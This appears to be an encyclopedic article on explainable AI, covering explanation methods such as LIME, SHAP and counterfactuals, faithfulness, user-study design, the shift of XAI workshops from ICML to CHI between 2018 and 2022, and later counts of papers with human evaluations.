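# How explainable-AI workshops turned to user studies and human-centered explanation, 2018–2022

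## What is an explanation of a machine-learning model, and how can it be tested?

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the outputs or behavior of AI systems understandable to people. The term goes back to expert systems, programs that followed hand-written rules, and it returned to wide use in the 2010s, when hospitals, lenders and courts adopted models that learn their rules from data. Often nobody could read those rules. Around 2018, researchers who built explanations for these models met mainly at machine-learning workshops and seldom tested the explanations on people. By 2022, part of this work had moved to conferences on human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, and experiments there often found that explanations did not help. There are several kinds of explanation and several ways to test them.

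### A model anyone can read

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with this formula, where income and debt are in thousands of pounds:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 5 × years in current job

The bank lends to applicants who score 70 points or more. An applicant earns £30,000, owes £10,000 and has held her job for two years. Her score is 60 − 30 + 10 = 40, so the bank refuses her.

The formula is an inherently interpretable model, meaning that a person can read its decision rule directly. A clerk can check the arithmetic, predict the next applicant's result, and notice that the formula leaves out savings. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that such models should replace opaque ones in high-stakes decisions. Rudin disputed many researchers' assumption that the switch would reduce accuracy, at least for data that come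 in meaningful columns, as the bank's do. One example was COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, but by Rudin's account a three-rule model that uses only age and number of past crimes is just as accurate.

A model with visible weights can still be hard to understand. If the bank's formula had 300 inputs, the clerk could look up each weight and still not know why the applicant failed.

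### Explaining a model nobody can read

If the bank replaces the formula with a neural network that takes the same three inputs, the decision rule is spread over thousands of weights. Finding out why the network refused the applicant then requires a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training.

The most common kind is a feature attribution, which gives each input a score for its influence on the output. Even for the old formula, these scores depend on whom the applicant is compared with. One could credit her income with +60, her debt with −30 and her job with +10. Those scores are relative to somebody who has no income, no debt and no time in the job. Suppose instead that she is compared with the average applicant, who earns £40,000, owes £5,000 and has four years in the job, for a score of 85. Her income then counts for −20, her debt for −15 and her job for −10.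 Her income has changed from the best point in her favor to the main reason for the refusal, although the model is the same. SHAP, a popular attribution method, divides the credit among inputs using a rule from cooperative game theory, as *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2022) describes in a survey of the main techniques.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is another popular attribution method. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any model that one can run, with no view of the inside. For the refused applicant, a program would first make up several thousand similar applicants, some with a little more income, some with a little less debt. It would run the network on each of them and record the scores. Applicants close to the real one would get a large weight and distant ones a small weight. Finally the program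 would fit a short linear formula to the weighted results and show its coefficients to the user. In symbols, with $f$ for the network, $x$ for the applicant and $g$ for a candidate formula, LIME looks for the $g$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here each $z$ is a made-up applicant, $\pi_x(z)$ weights $z$ by its closeness to $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complexity, in practice by capping the number of inputs in the formula. For text, the program deletes words instead of shifting numbers, and for images, it grays out patches.

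A LIME explanation is local, so it can be right about how the model treats applicants similar to one person and wrong about the model as a whole. Suppose the network ignores debts below £8,000 and takes off three points for each £1,000 above that. LIME would give debt a large weight around the refused applicant, who owes £10,000, and no weight around an applicant who owes £2,000. If the neighborhood included debts on both sides of £8,000, the weight would fall somewhere in between. The explanation can also vary by chance, because the made-up applicants are a random sample. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified this sampling as one source of uncertainty that users of LIME should not overlook.

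Such an explanation can still reveal a fault in a model that is not apparent from its accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

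A saliency map is a feature attribution for images. If the bank's network also read a scanned payslip, the map would highlight the pixels that most affected the score, perhaps those around the salary figure. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) computed such maps from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each pixel changes. Rudin objected that such a map doesn't show what the network does with the highlighted pixels. In one of Rudin's examples, a photograph's map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as its map for "transverse flute". Similarly, the loan applicant would learn that the salary figure mattered, but not whether it was too low or merely blurred.

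A prototype is a representative example from the data that helps explain a decision by comparison. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) notes that people often categorize things in the same way. The bank could tell the applicant that her case resembles an earlier one it also refused, with an income of £31,000, a debt of £11,000 and one year in the job. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) describes how prototypes can serve as post hoc explanations or be built into the model. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) built them into a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The model has 20 prototypes for each answer and assigns every new person to the answer of the closest one. It measures closeness by distances inside the network, so the person who sees the prototype may have to guess what the two cases have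 in common.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, during a legal debate over whether European data-protection law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. In their example, a lender refused a loan at an income of £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. The bank's formula gives the same answer for its applicant, since at £45,000 she scores 90 − 30 + 10 = 70. But she would also have reached 70 by paying off her whole debt, or with eight years in the job instead of two. All three counterfactuals are true, but which is the "smallest" change depends on how one compares pounds with years, and which is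 useful depends on what she can do. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggested that several varied counterfactuals may often serve better than the nearest one.

### One decision, or the workings of the network?

None of these explanations requires the applicant to know how the network works internally. Wachter and colleagues considered this an advantage because a modern model's internal state can include millions of variables, which they judged extremely hard to convey to a layperson in a usable form. A counterfactual describes only how the decision depended on facts outside the model.

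A researcher might instead ask about the layers of intermediate numbers between the same network's three inputs and its score. For example, does one of those numbers track the ratio of debt to income, and what happens to the score if the researcher sets it to zero? These are questions about model internals, the subject of what later became mechanistic interpretability. An answer could be correct and important but of no use to the applicant.

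Early work on image networks both studied the networks' internals and explained their outputs. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented a technique for showing what excites individual feature maps, which are intermediate layers' responses to an image. It also covered up parts of a picture to see which of them drove the classification.

### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects what the model computes. Faithfulness is hardly in question for the bank's original formula, which is its own explanation, but it is the main concern with post hoc explanations. Rudin argues that if an explanation matched the model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. She concludes that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, and that one that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong on the other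 10%.

An explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model reaches them. If applicants from certain postcodes tend to have low incomes and large debts, a simple rule about postcodes might reproduce most of the refusals made by a bank's neural network, although the network never receives a postcode. An applicant who read that rule would misunderstand why the bank had refused her. Rudin made this criticism of a well-known analysis by the news organization ProPublica, which fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

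Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. They argued that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also asked for evidence that supposedly self-explaining models give faithful explanations. Some researchers had treated attention weights, the numbers that set how strongly a language model draws on each word, as a built-in explanation until several papers in 2019 cast doubt on that use.

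One common test is erasure, in which a researcher removes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the output changes as expected. In the loan formula, replacing the applicant's debt with the average debt raises her score from 40 to 55, exactly the 15 points attributed to debt. With a neural network the match is rarely so exact, and Jacovi and Goldberg thought strict faithfulness so unlikely that they called for measuring the degree of faithfulness instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis of November 2026, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because different measures rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

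### Three levels of test

Whether an explanation helps a person is a separate question from whether it is faithful to the model. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers mostly judged helpfulness by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". They divided the possible tests into three levels.

| Level | Who takes part | Task | Loan example |
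|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | The intended users | The real task, or part of it | Loan officers decide applications with the explanation on screen |
| Human-grounded | Usually lay people | A simplified task | Volunteers predict whether the model will refuse an applicant |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | An automatic measure | A program counts the inputs that the explanation mentions |

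Application-grounded tests give the strongest evidence but are the hardest to run, since loan officers and doctors are difficult to recruit. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended comparing the software's explanations with ones that human colleagues write, a demanding standard. For human-grounded tests, they suggested asking participants to choose the better of two explanations, to predict the model's output from an input and an explanation (which tests simulatability), or to say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Automatic measures are easy to run and repeat, but Doshi-Velez and Kim thought them most appropriate after experiments with people had validated the type of model. For example, scoring explanations by their brevity makes sense only if short explanations help people. In 2017 they listed as an open question whether success in tests that are easier to run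 predicts success in harder ones.

### What to look for in a user study

Suppose loan officers who see the network's recommendation and an explanation make the right decision 80% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, the condition it is compared with. If officers who see the recommendation alone also reach 80%, the explanation did not improve their accuracy. If officers with no AI reach 70%, the recommendation probably helped. If the network by itself reaches 85%, the bank would have made more correct decisions without the officers. The experiment has then failed to find complementary performance, in which person and AI together beat either alone. A study that reports only one of these comparisons can make the same explanation look like a success or a failure.

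Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations help people predict a model's outputs. Because people also learn from plain examples, participants first studied 16 examples without explanations and made predictions, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. Hase and Bansal say no earlier experiment of this type had included such a control.

Experimenters also have to decide which conditions each participant sees. In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one, so one group gets explanations and another does not. In a within-subjects design, every participant goes through all the conditions. This requires fewer people, because each person serves as their own comparison, but practice in the first condition can carry over into the next. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 papers with user studies of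 explanations. Slightly more than 55% used between-subjects designs, usually with 30 participants or more and in one case with 1,250. About 30% used within-subjects designs, which are useful when experts are scarce; one such study had five radiologists. The rest combined the two designs.

Researchers must also choose what to measure. For a self-reported measure, participants give their own view, such as how far they agree with the statement "I understand this decision algorithm". For an objective measure, researchers test participants' understanding, for instance by asking them to predict the decision on the next applicant. Rong and colleagues warn that perceived and actual understanding often differ. Researchers can also measure trust in both ways, with a questionnaire or by counting how often people follow the model's advice. Because that advice can be wrong, careful studies separately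 count the cases in which people accept a wrong recommendation, which is called over-reliance.

Even a well-run user study with objective measures cannot establish that an explanation is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs that came with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights showed nothing about how the model reached its output.

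### Conferences and workshops

Computer scientists publish much of their research at annual conferences, and reviewers at different conferences expect different kinds of evidence. ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) are two of the main machine-learning conferences. ACM CHI is the leading international conference on human-computer interaction. ACM IUI covers intelligent user interfaces, where AI and human-computer interaction overlap. ACM FAccT brings together computer scientists and people from other disciplines who work on fairness, accountability and transparency.

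A workshop is a smaller meeting, typically lasting one day, attached to one of these conferences. The main conference publishes finished, refereed papers in its proceedings. ICML's 2026 call asks workshops to lean more than the main conference toward new ideas, open problems and interdisciplinary topics. In *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues describe workshops as places to discuss work in progress and form communities. NeurIPS workshop papers do not enter the proceedings, so authors can develop them further and publish them elsewhere. Rudin's case against post hoc explanations began as a workshop paper whose title started with "Please".

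## Which workshops turned to human-centered explanation, and how far did the field follow?

Machine-learning researchers and HCI researchers held separate workshops on explanation. The main one at ICML was the Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI), which began in 2016. CHI has hosted a series on human-centered explainable AI (HCXAI) since 2021. Human-centered explanation starts from who needs an explanation, for what purpose and in what setting. Calls for papers are useful evidence of a change of interest because organizers use them to describe the work they hope to see. WHI's organizers turned toward practical use in 2020, and HCXAI began the next year with entirely different organizers. Published papers changed less, at least at the large machine-learning conferences, where about one explanation paper in nine includes a user study.

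### WHI from 2016 to 2018

The first WHI took place at ICML in New York in June 2016. Been Kim, Dmitry Malioutov and Kush Varshney edited the proceedings, which list 24 papers. Most of the titles name a model or an algorithm, but the program was broader. One paper discussed European Union rules on automated decisions and the "right to explanation". Another examined whether people and neural networks look at the same parts of a picture when they answer questions about it.

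The second edition, at ICML in Sydney in August 2017, had only nine papers. Adrian Weller joined as an editor. On the ICML website, the organizers gave examples of people who increasingly use predictive models for critical decisions: doctors who choose treatments, judges who sentence convicts, and executives who decide whether to enter a market. They wrote that black-box models offer such people "little comfort" and proposed developing methods that produce interpretable and accurate models. The list of topics included the psychology of human concept learning, but not testing explanations on users such as doctors or judges.

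WHI 2018 met at ICML in Stockholm in July. The ICML program listed a ten-minute talk for each of the workshop's 17 papers. Rudin gave an invited talk on recent algorithms for interpretable models. The other invited speakers were Barbara Engelhardt, a computational biologist, and Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, who work on visualization.

Each of the 17 papers can be placed in one of five classes, based on the main contribution indicated by its title. Human experiments study how people respond to something. Tests examine existing explanation methods, applications center on a particular field of use, and conceptual papers offer an argument or framework instead of an algorithm. The remaining papers count as new methods.

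| Class | Papers | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 8 | Neural decision trees; contrastive explanations; locality in surrogate models; explanation by data perturbation; knowledge-base embeddings; diverse rules; counterfactuals in natural language; discovery in image collections |
| Test or analysis of existing methods | 3 | Robustness of explanation methods; a benchmark for them; the mathematics of saliency maps with added noise |
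| Conceptual | 3 | Roles of the people around a system; an argument from detection theory; lessons from education |
| Application | 2 | Insurance fraud; electrocardiograms |
| Human experiment | 1 | Stated accuracy and trust |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The paper on locality is about choosing the neighborhood in methods like LIME and could be counted as a test, which would change the top two rows to seven and four. A method paper may also include a small user study that its title doesn't mention, so the count of one human experiment is a minimum. Either way, 11 of the 17 papers are about explanation algorithms and their properties.

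In the one human experiment at WHI 2018, Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach asked whether a model's stated accuracy affects how much people trust it. None of the workshop's paper titles described an experiment that tested an explanation on people.

*Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection* (2018) came closest to what Doshi-Velez and Kim had described a year earlier as the strongest kind of test, one with the intended users doing their real task. In a case study at one large insurance firm, Collaris, Vink and van Wijk worked with a fraud team that used dashboards explaining individual predictions. They reported that the explanations dramatically sped up the filtering of possible fraud cases.

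Two of the conceptual papers anticipated what the CHI organizers would later ask for. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argued that nobody should call a system interpretable without saying to whom. They distinguished six roles, using a loan application as one example. The lender or an outside developer creates the system, customer-facing staff operate it, and more senior staff set the policy for turning its output into a decision. The decision is about the applicant, earlier applicants supplied the training data, and a regulator or ombudsman may examine the whole process. These people's goals can conflict. The applicant wants to know how to get a better score, while the lender may worry that applicants who understand the system will game it.

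In *AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning*, Conati, Porayska-Pomsta and Mavrikis (2018) proposed research on intelligent tutoring systems as a starting point for interpretable AI in other high-stakes settings. Researchers in that field had spent years building tools that show a system's model of a student's knowledge and emotions, to support learning and teaching. The third conceptual paper, *Why Interpretability in Machine Learning?* by Varshney, Khanduri and colleagues (2018), was more mathematical and drew on the theory of distributed detection, which deals with combining evidence from several sensors.

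### The end of WHI

In 2019, WHI's organizers joined those of a workshop on interactive data analysis to run ICML's *Human In the Loop Learning (HILL)* (2019) instead of holding WHI separately. The afternoon included an hour of contributed talks on interpretability, followed by a 75-minute discussion with Solon Barocas and Peter Eckersley about a California bill on pretrial release and detention.

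The two workshops separated again in 2020. HILL held its second edition at ICML without any of the WHI organizers, and WHI returned to ICML for its fifth edition, held online in July. In the ICML (2020) call, the WHI organizers announced a special focus on "Interpretability in Practice" and encouraged papers on applications, requirements and tools for specific groups, such as lawyers, policymakers, finance experts and medical professionals.

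The 2020 call kept all ten topics from 2017, slightly reworded, and added three: experience with deploying interpretability at scale, transparent models that auditors can check, and interdisciplinary work on transparency. The speakers changed more than the topics. In 2018 they had all been technical researchers. In 2020 the organizers invited Mason Kortz from Harvard Law School, Sandra Wachter, whose work on counterfactual explanations had come out of a legal debate, and Li Xuchun from Singapore's financial regulator, along with Doshi-Velez and the statistician Donald Rubin. "Practice" therefore covered deployment, regulation and the needs of particular professions. The organizers did not list user studies as a topic, though these would have fitted the theme.

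No sixth WHI seems to have followed. HILL met again at ICML in 2021, again without a WHI organizer, although two of its organizers, Trevor Darrell and Zeynep Akata, had co-written a WHI paper in 2018. Some WHI organizers continued similar work elsewhere. Umang Bhatt, Weller and Alice Xiang, who had all helped organize WHI 2020, contributed to a paper on explainability for "external stakeholders" at the explainable AI workshop of IJCAI 2020, a general artificial intelligence conference. Weller also helped organize a new workshop at NeurIPS in 2021.

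### Explanation at IUI, FAccT and CHI

HCI researchers had taken up explanation well before WHI ended. IUI has hosted workshops on it since 2018, first called Explainable Smart Systems and later Transparency and Explanation in Smart Systems (TExSS). Experiments published at the main IUI conference in 2019 included one on how explanations affect people's judgments of a model's fairness, co-written by Q. Vera Liao, and one by Upol Ehsan, Mark Riedl and others in which a program explained its moves in the video game Frogger in plain English. Liao, Ehsan and Riedl later helped found HCXAI.

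FAccT, which began in 2018 as FAT*, also published explanation papers from its first year. One of them, on interpretable active learning, had appeared at WHI in 2017. The 2020 conference included proposed "fact sheets" for assessing explanation methods and an experiment by Liao and two colleagues on how explanations and confidence scores affect decisions made with AI advice.

CHI had held workshops on human-centered machine learning since at least 2016. *HCMLP2019* (2019) aimed to recast machine-learning research in terms of human goals. Explanation was one of several subjects on the program, and the proposal, *CHI 2019 HCML Perspectives Workshop* (2019), also covered helping non-experts build their own models. HCXAI was the first CHI workshop series devoted to explanation.

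### HCXAI in 2021 and 2022

The first HCXAI workshop took place online in May 2021. The organizers had planned for about 30 participants and at most 40 (Ehsan, Mara and colleagues, 2021, *Operationalizing Human-Centered Perspectives in Explainable AI*), but more than 100 people from over 14 countries attended. The organizers received more than 50 submissions and accepted 24, according to the proposal for the second edition (Ehsan, Wintersberger and colleagues, 2022, *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*).

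CHI's 2021 workshop call, *HCXAI2021*, was built around the questions of who, why and where. For a refused loan, "who" might be the applicant, the clerk or the regulator. "Why" might be to contest the decision or to find an error in the model, and "where" covers the type of application and the organization around it. Tomsett and colleagues had asked about "who" three years earlier in one of 17 papers at WHI, but at CHI the question was a premise of the whole workshop.

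The two series also differed over measurement. "Quantifying and axiomatizing interpretability" was the first topic on WHI's list in both 2017 and 2020. The HCXAI organizers wanted evaluation methods that would transfer between settings, but they also asked about the pitfalls of standard metrics, since an explanation that is good for one person may be poor for another. They particularly welcomed participants from the Global South, whom they considered under-represented in XAI.

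A workshop could be human-centered without requiring participants to have run user studies. The HCXAI organizers asked for papers of up to four pages that take "a well-justified position", and listed study results among the examples of suitable submissions, along with literature reviews, industrial perspectives and work in progress.

For 2022 the organizers added the question of "when" to explain. A physician might have no time for an explanation during a busy shift but want to study it afterward. The organizers also added more questions about harm, some of which concerned companies that use explanations to win more trust than a system deserves, explanations that do this by accident, and "ethics washing", or paying lip service to AI ethics.

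### Human-Centered AI at NeurIPS

Human-centered work also reached NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, where the first Human-Centered AI workshop met online in December 2021. Its scope was much wider than that of WHI or HCXAI. Explanation, transparency and trust together made up one of its 15 themes, and the organizers asked which types of explanation help whom in concrete settings. Of the 40 papers on the workshop's website, six mention explanation or XAI in their titles. One is titled "Expose Uncertainty, Instill Distrust, Avoid Explanations", and another is a study of how different explanations affect lay people's trust in automated symptom checkers.

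In 2022 the NeurIPS workshop opened its panels with one on explainable AI. It had three papers, all with evidence about people:

- Sunnie Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 users of a real AI application, and found that what users wanted from explanations depended on how much they knew about AI and about the application's subject.
- Himabindu Lakkaraju, Dylan Slack and colleagues interviewed doctors, other healthcare professionals and policymakers. Many were dissatisfied with one-off explanations such as lists of important features, and would have preferred to ask questions in a conversation.
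- Sharon Ferguson and colleagues compared the explanations that people and AI systems gave for judging a text to be sexist.

None of the three papers introduced a new explanation algorithm, whereas about half of those at WHI 2018 did. The comparison is a little unfair, because a panel on explanation at a human-centered workshop is likely to attract papers without new algorithms. Still, it shows that by 2022 a researcher could present interviews about explanations at NeurIPS and have them treated as a contribution in their own right.

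### Who took part in more than one series

| Person | WHI | HCXAI | Human-Centered AI at NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adrian Weller | Editor or organizer, 2017–2020 | | Organizer, 2021 |
| Cynthia Rudin | Speaker, 2018 | | Speaker, 2021 |
| Fernanda Viégas | Speaker, 2018 | | Speaker, 2022 |
| Jennifer Wortman Vaughan | Author, 2018 | | Author, 2021 and 2022 |
| Sandra Wachter | Speaker, 2020 | Organizer, 2021 | |
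| Q. Vera Liao | | Organizer, 2021 and 2022 | Session chair, 2022 |
| Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl | | Organizers from 2021 | Authors, 2021 |
| Elizabeth Anne Watkins | | Organizer from 2022 | Author, 2021 and 2022 |

Wachter is the only person in the table who links WHI to HCXAI directly. None of the eight people who organized the first HCXAI had organized WHI. Hal Daumé III is a further connection, through ICML itself. He was a program chair of ICML in 2020, the year of the last WHI, and helped organize HCXAI in 2022. Most of the overlap is through the NeurIPS workshop, which drew people from both WHI and HCXAI.

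Researchers who already published at IUI, FAccT and CHI started their own workshop series just as the main machine-learning workshop on the subject was ending, so it would be misleading to describe the change as one community moving from ICML to CHI. Some researchers involved in WHI joined human-centered events, but mostly at a machine-learning conference.

### HCXAI since 2022

HCXAI has continued at CHI. For the third edition, Ehsan, Wintersberger and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*, called for "actionable" results such as design guidelines and principles for accountability. In a paper of the same title, Ehsan, Watkins and colleagues (2024) asked whether opening the black box was still a realistic goal for large language models. By then Sunnie Kim, who was on the 2022 NeurIPS panel, had joined the organizers.

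The sixth and latest edition was on the CHI (2026) list of workshops and focused on AI agents, which plan several steps ahead and use other software to carry them out. *Human Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)* (2026) argued that users need to understand the chain of actions an agent could set off, the risks involved and why a response takes so long. Most XAI methods were made for models that give a single output, like the bank's loan score. The organizers admitted that their own expanded frameworks also struggled with agents.

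Workshops at other HCI conferences have covered related subjects. Those at ACM IUI (2026) included one on human oversight of AI and one on communicating uncertainty. HCI International's workshop *On the importance of explanation content for explainable AI* (2026), held in July, was about how to find out from people what an explanation should contain.

### Two counts of user studies

A few dozen people can keep a workshop going, so the workshops alone do not show how widely XAI researchers adopted user studies. Two groups have tried to measure this, and their results differ by more than a factor of ten.

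The lower figure comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of research papers and preprints, for terms such as "explainable AI" and "interpretable machine learning", and found 18,254 papers. Of these, 253 also had a phrase like "human experiment" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract. Three people scored each of the 253 papers and found that 16 were off topic, 109 had no evaluation with people, and 128 had one. Those 128 are 0.7% of the 18,254.

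That percentage is best read as a lower limit, because Suh and colleagues did not check the other 18,001 papers for user studies. Their extra condition required "human", "user" or a similar word just before "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview". The word "study" was not on the list, so the search would have missed a paper whose abstract said "we ran a user study with 200 participants" and used none of the listed phrases. Suh and colleagues anticipated such doubts, arguing that even a tenfold error would only bring the share to 7%, but they had no sample of the excluded papers from which to estimate the error.

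Their reading of the 253 papers is more reliable, and in some ways more worrying. All of these papers used words that suggest an evaluation with people, but 46% of those on topic reported none. Of the 128 that did report one, 13 gave no number of participants. Some of these evaluations relied on two or three experts, and many asked crude yes-or-no questions, such as whether the participant found the method explainable.

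The higher figure comes from *Position* (2026), by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin, Vaughan and Lakkaraju. They searched abstracts by keyword, only from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations, another leading machine-learning venue), and used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select the papers that were mainly about explainability. They then used the model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the 617 remaining papers, including whether its authors claimed to have run a user study with real people. The answer was yes for 11%, or about 65 papers, while 77% proposed a new method and 56% reported a test of faithfulness.

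| | Suh and colleagues | Moshkovitz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the total | 18,254 with XAI terms in the title or abstract | 617 that a language model judged to be mainly about explainability |
| Period | About a decade | 2023–2024 |
| Venues | All those in Scopus, without workshop papers | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR |
| Search for user studies | Phrases in titles and abstracts, then human readers for 253 papers | A language model's answer for every paper |
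| Share with human evaluation | 0.7% | 11% |

Most of the gap probably comes from these differences in method. Suh and colleagues divided by the number of papers that used XAI vocabulary, and could only find user studies that a paper mentioned near the top in the right words. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a much smaller, more selective set of papers and asked whether each one included a user study.

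The 11% figure is also uncertain because the language model behind it was checked on so few answers. Moshkovitz and colleagues answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with the model on 88%. There were 20 different questions, so each was checked only about once on average. Because user studies are rare, even a modest error rate could distort the figure. If the model wrongly answered "yes" for 12% of the papers without a user study, those mistakes alone would produce a figure of about 11%. The question is easy, so the true error rate is probably much lower, but the check was too small to show it.

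Some of the 617 papers also had little reason to include users. About 19% were on mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to reverse engineer a network's computations, often to learn how it works rather than to help an end user. Moshkovitz and colleagues said their criticism was not mainly aimed at such research. But even if none of these papers had a user study, excluding them would raise the share of papers with user studies to only about 13%.

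The share was between 9% and 11% at all six conferences counted (NeurIPS and ICML in 2023 and 2024, and ICLR in 2024 and 2025), with no sign of growth over that short period. It is harder to say whether the share had risen since 2018, because nobody has applied the same method to the earlier years. Suh and colleagues mention a review by Nauta and colleagues, which found that one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences included an evaluation with users. That review selected papers differently, so the two results don't establish that the share fell.

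As a check, Moshkovitz and colleagues ran the same procedure on two 2025 conferences, CVPR (computer vision) and ACL (language processing). User studies appeared in 19% of the explanation papers at CVPR and 20% at ACL. The researchers described the overall trends as similar, although these rates are nearly twice as high as at the machine-learning conferences. The percentages also appear to come from small samples, since they fit 5 of 26 papers at CVPR and 11 of 56 at ACL, not the full sets of 79 and 108 papers that the procedure identified.

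Neither count covers HCI well. Moshkovitz and colleagues left out HCI conferences, noting that user studies are more common there. Suh and colleagues searched a database broad enough to include HCI research, but they did not break down their results by venue, and they left open whether papers with human evaluations appear more often at CHI than at NeurIPS. They also excluded workshop papers, including those from WHI, HCXAI and TExSS. Both figures are therefore compatible with many user studies at CHI and IUI, but they are evidence against the idea that user studies had become routine where most new explanation methods appear.

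### What people who use explanations say they do

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used post hoc explanations. About 71% worked at universities and 18% in industry, so the answers reflect research projects more than company projects. Feature attribution was by far the most common approach, and the 24 respondents who had used it named 16 different techniques between them. Asked why they had picked a particular method, 18 said it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 said it was popular, and only 10 mentioned rigorous research behind it.

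Half of the respondents had made explanations for experts in fields other than machine learning, and ten had made them for people with no expertise, but only four had run a user study. Fifteen had compared their explanations with expert knowledge, 13 had done sanity checks and 12 had used a quantitative measure. Eight had not evaluated their explanations, and most of these assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations.

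Moshkovitz and colleagues took this as evidence that evaluation is haphazard. The point about user studies is weaker, though, because the question asked how respondents had evaluated the *correctness* of the explanations. As Jacovi and Goldberg had argued, a user study is a poor test of correctness, so someone who had tested whether explanations were useful might reasonably have left the box for user studies unticked.

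In answer to another question, 15 of the 34 respondents said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation, and 15 said they had found it difficult to understand the results or explain them to end users. Even so, 26 said the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues warned that people with good experiences may have been more likely to answer the survey, and that practitioners in earlier research had sometimes been enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood.

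## Why did researchers start testing explanations on people?

Between 2016 and 2020, researchers gave several reasons for testing explanations on people. A US defense agency made user experiments part of a large research program. The computer scientist Tim Miller and two colleagues argued that developers were relying on their own taste in explanations. Interviews then suggested that explanations rarely reached the people affected by a model's decisions. Together, these made a good case that developers could not judge for themselves whether an explanation was useful. But the evidence did not show that explanations designed around users would work better, and much of it was thin.

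### A funder asks for experiments

DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals from the US Defense Department's research agency, came before most of the academic arguments. It was meant to help end users who depend on an AI system, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of its recommendations to investigate. DARPA wanted each development team to build an explainable model and an interface for explaining it. A separate team would summarize the psychology of explanation, and a government evaluator would set common test problems.

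DARPA's explainable-AI program began in May 2017 with 11 development teams. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha wrote that an automatic measure of explainability would be convenient, but that explanations should be judged by how they help people. The teams therefore had to run experiments measuring users' satisfaction, understanding, trust and task performance. The evaluation plan had four conditions: the new system with explanations, the same system without them, the same system with partial explanations, and a state-of-the-art system that was not explainable. Comparing the first two isolates the effect of the explanations. The last helps check whether a team gave up too much accuracy to make its model explainable.

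Machine-learning researchers with this funding had to test explanations on people whether or not they found the academic case convincing.

### Designing for themselves

In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) complained that AI researchers were designing explanations for themselves. They borrowed the complaint from Alan Cooper's book *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*, which blamed bad software on programmers who did the same. Someone who knows a model very well is poorly placed to judge what a layperson will find useful.

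For evidence, they scanned the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI and judged 17 of its 23 articles to be on topic. Five of the 17 cited social-science research on explanation according to their table, but four according to their text. Of the 14 that had something to evaluate, four used data from human behavior. They gave only one on-topic article the top score for basing an algorithm on social science, and they also classed it as a survey with no algorithm to evaluate.

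Miller and colleagues' survey supports their complaint about social science better than their complaint about testing. Four of the 14 papers tested explanations on people, which is a minority but does not fit their statement that researchers were running no serious human experiments. One of the four was the LIME paper, which they praised. They called the survey lightweight, and they did not want every paper to include a human experiment.

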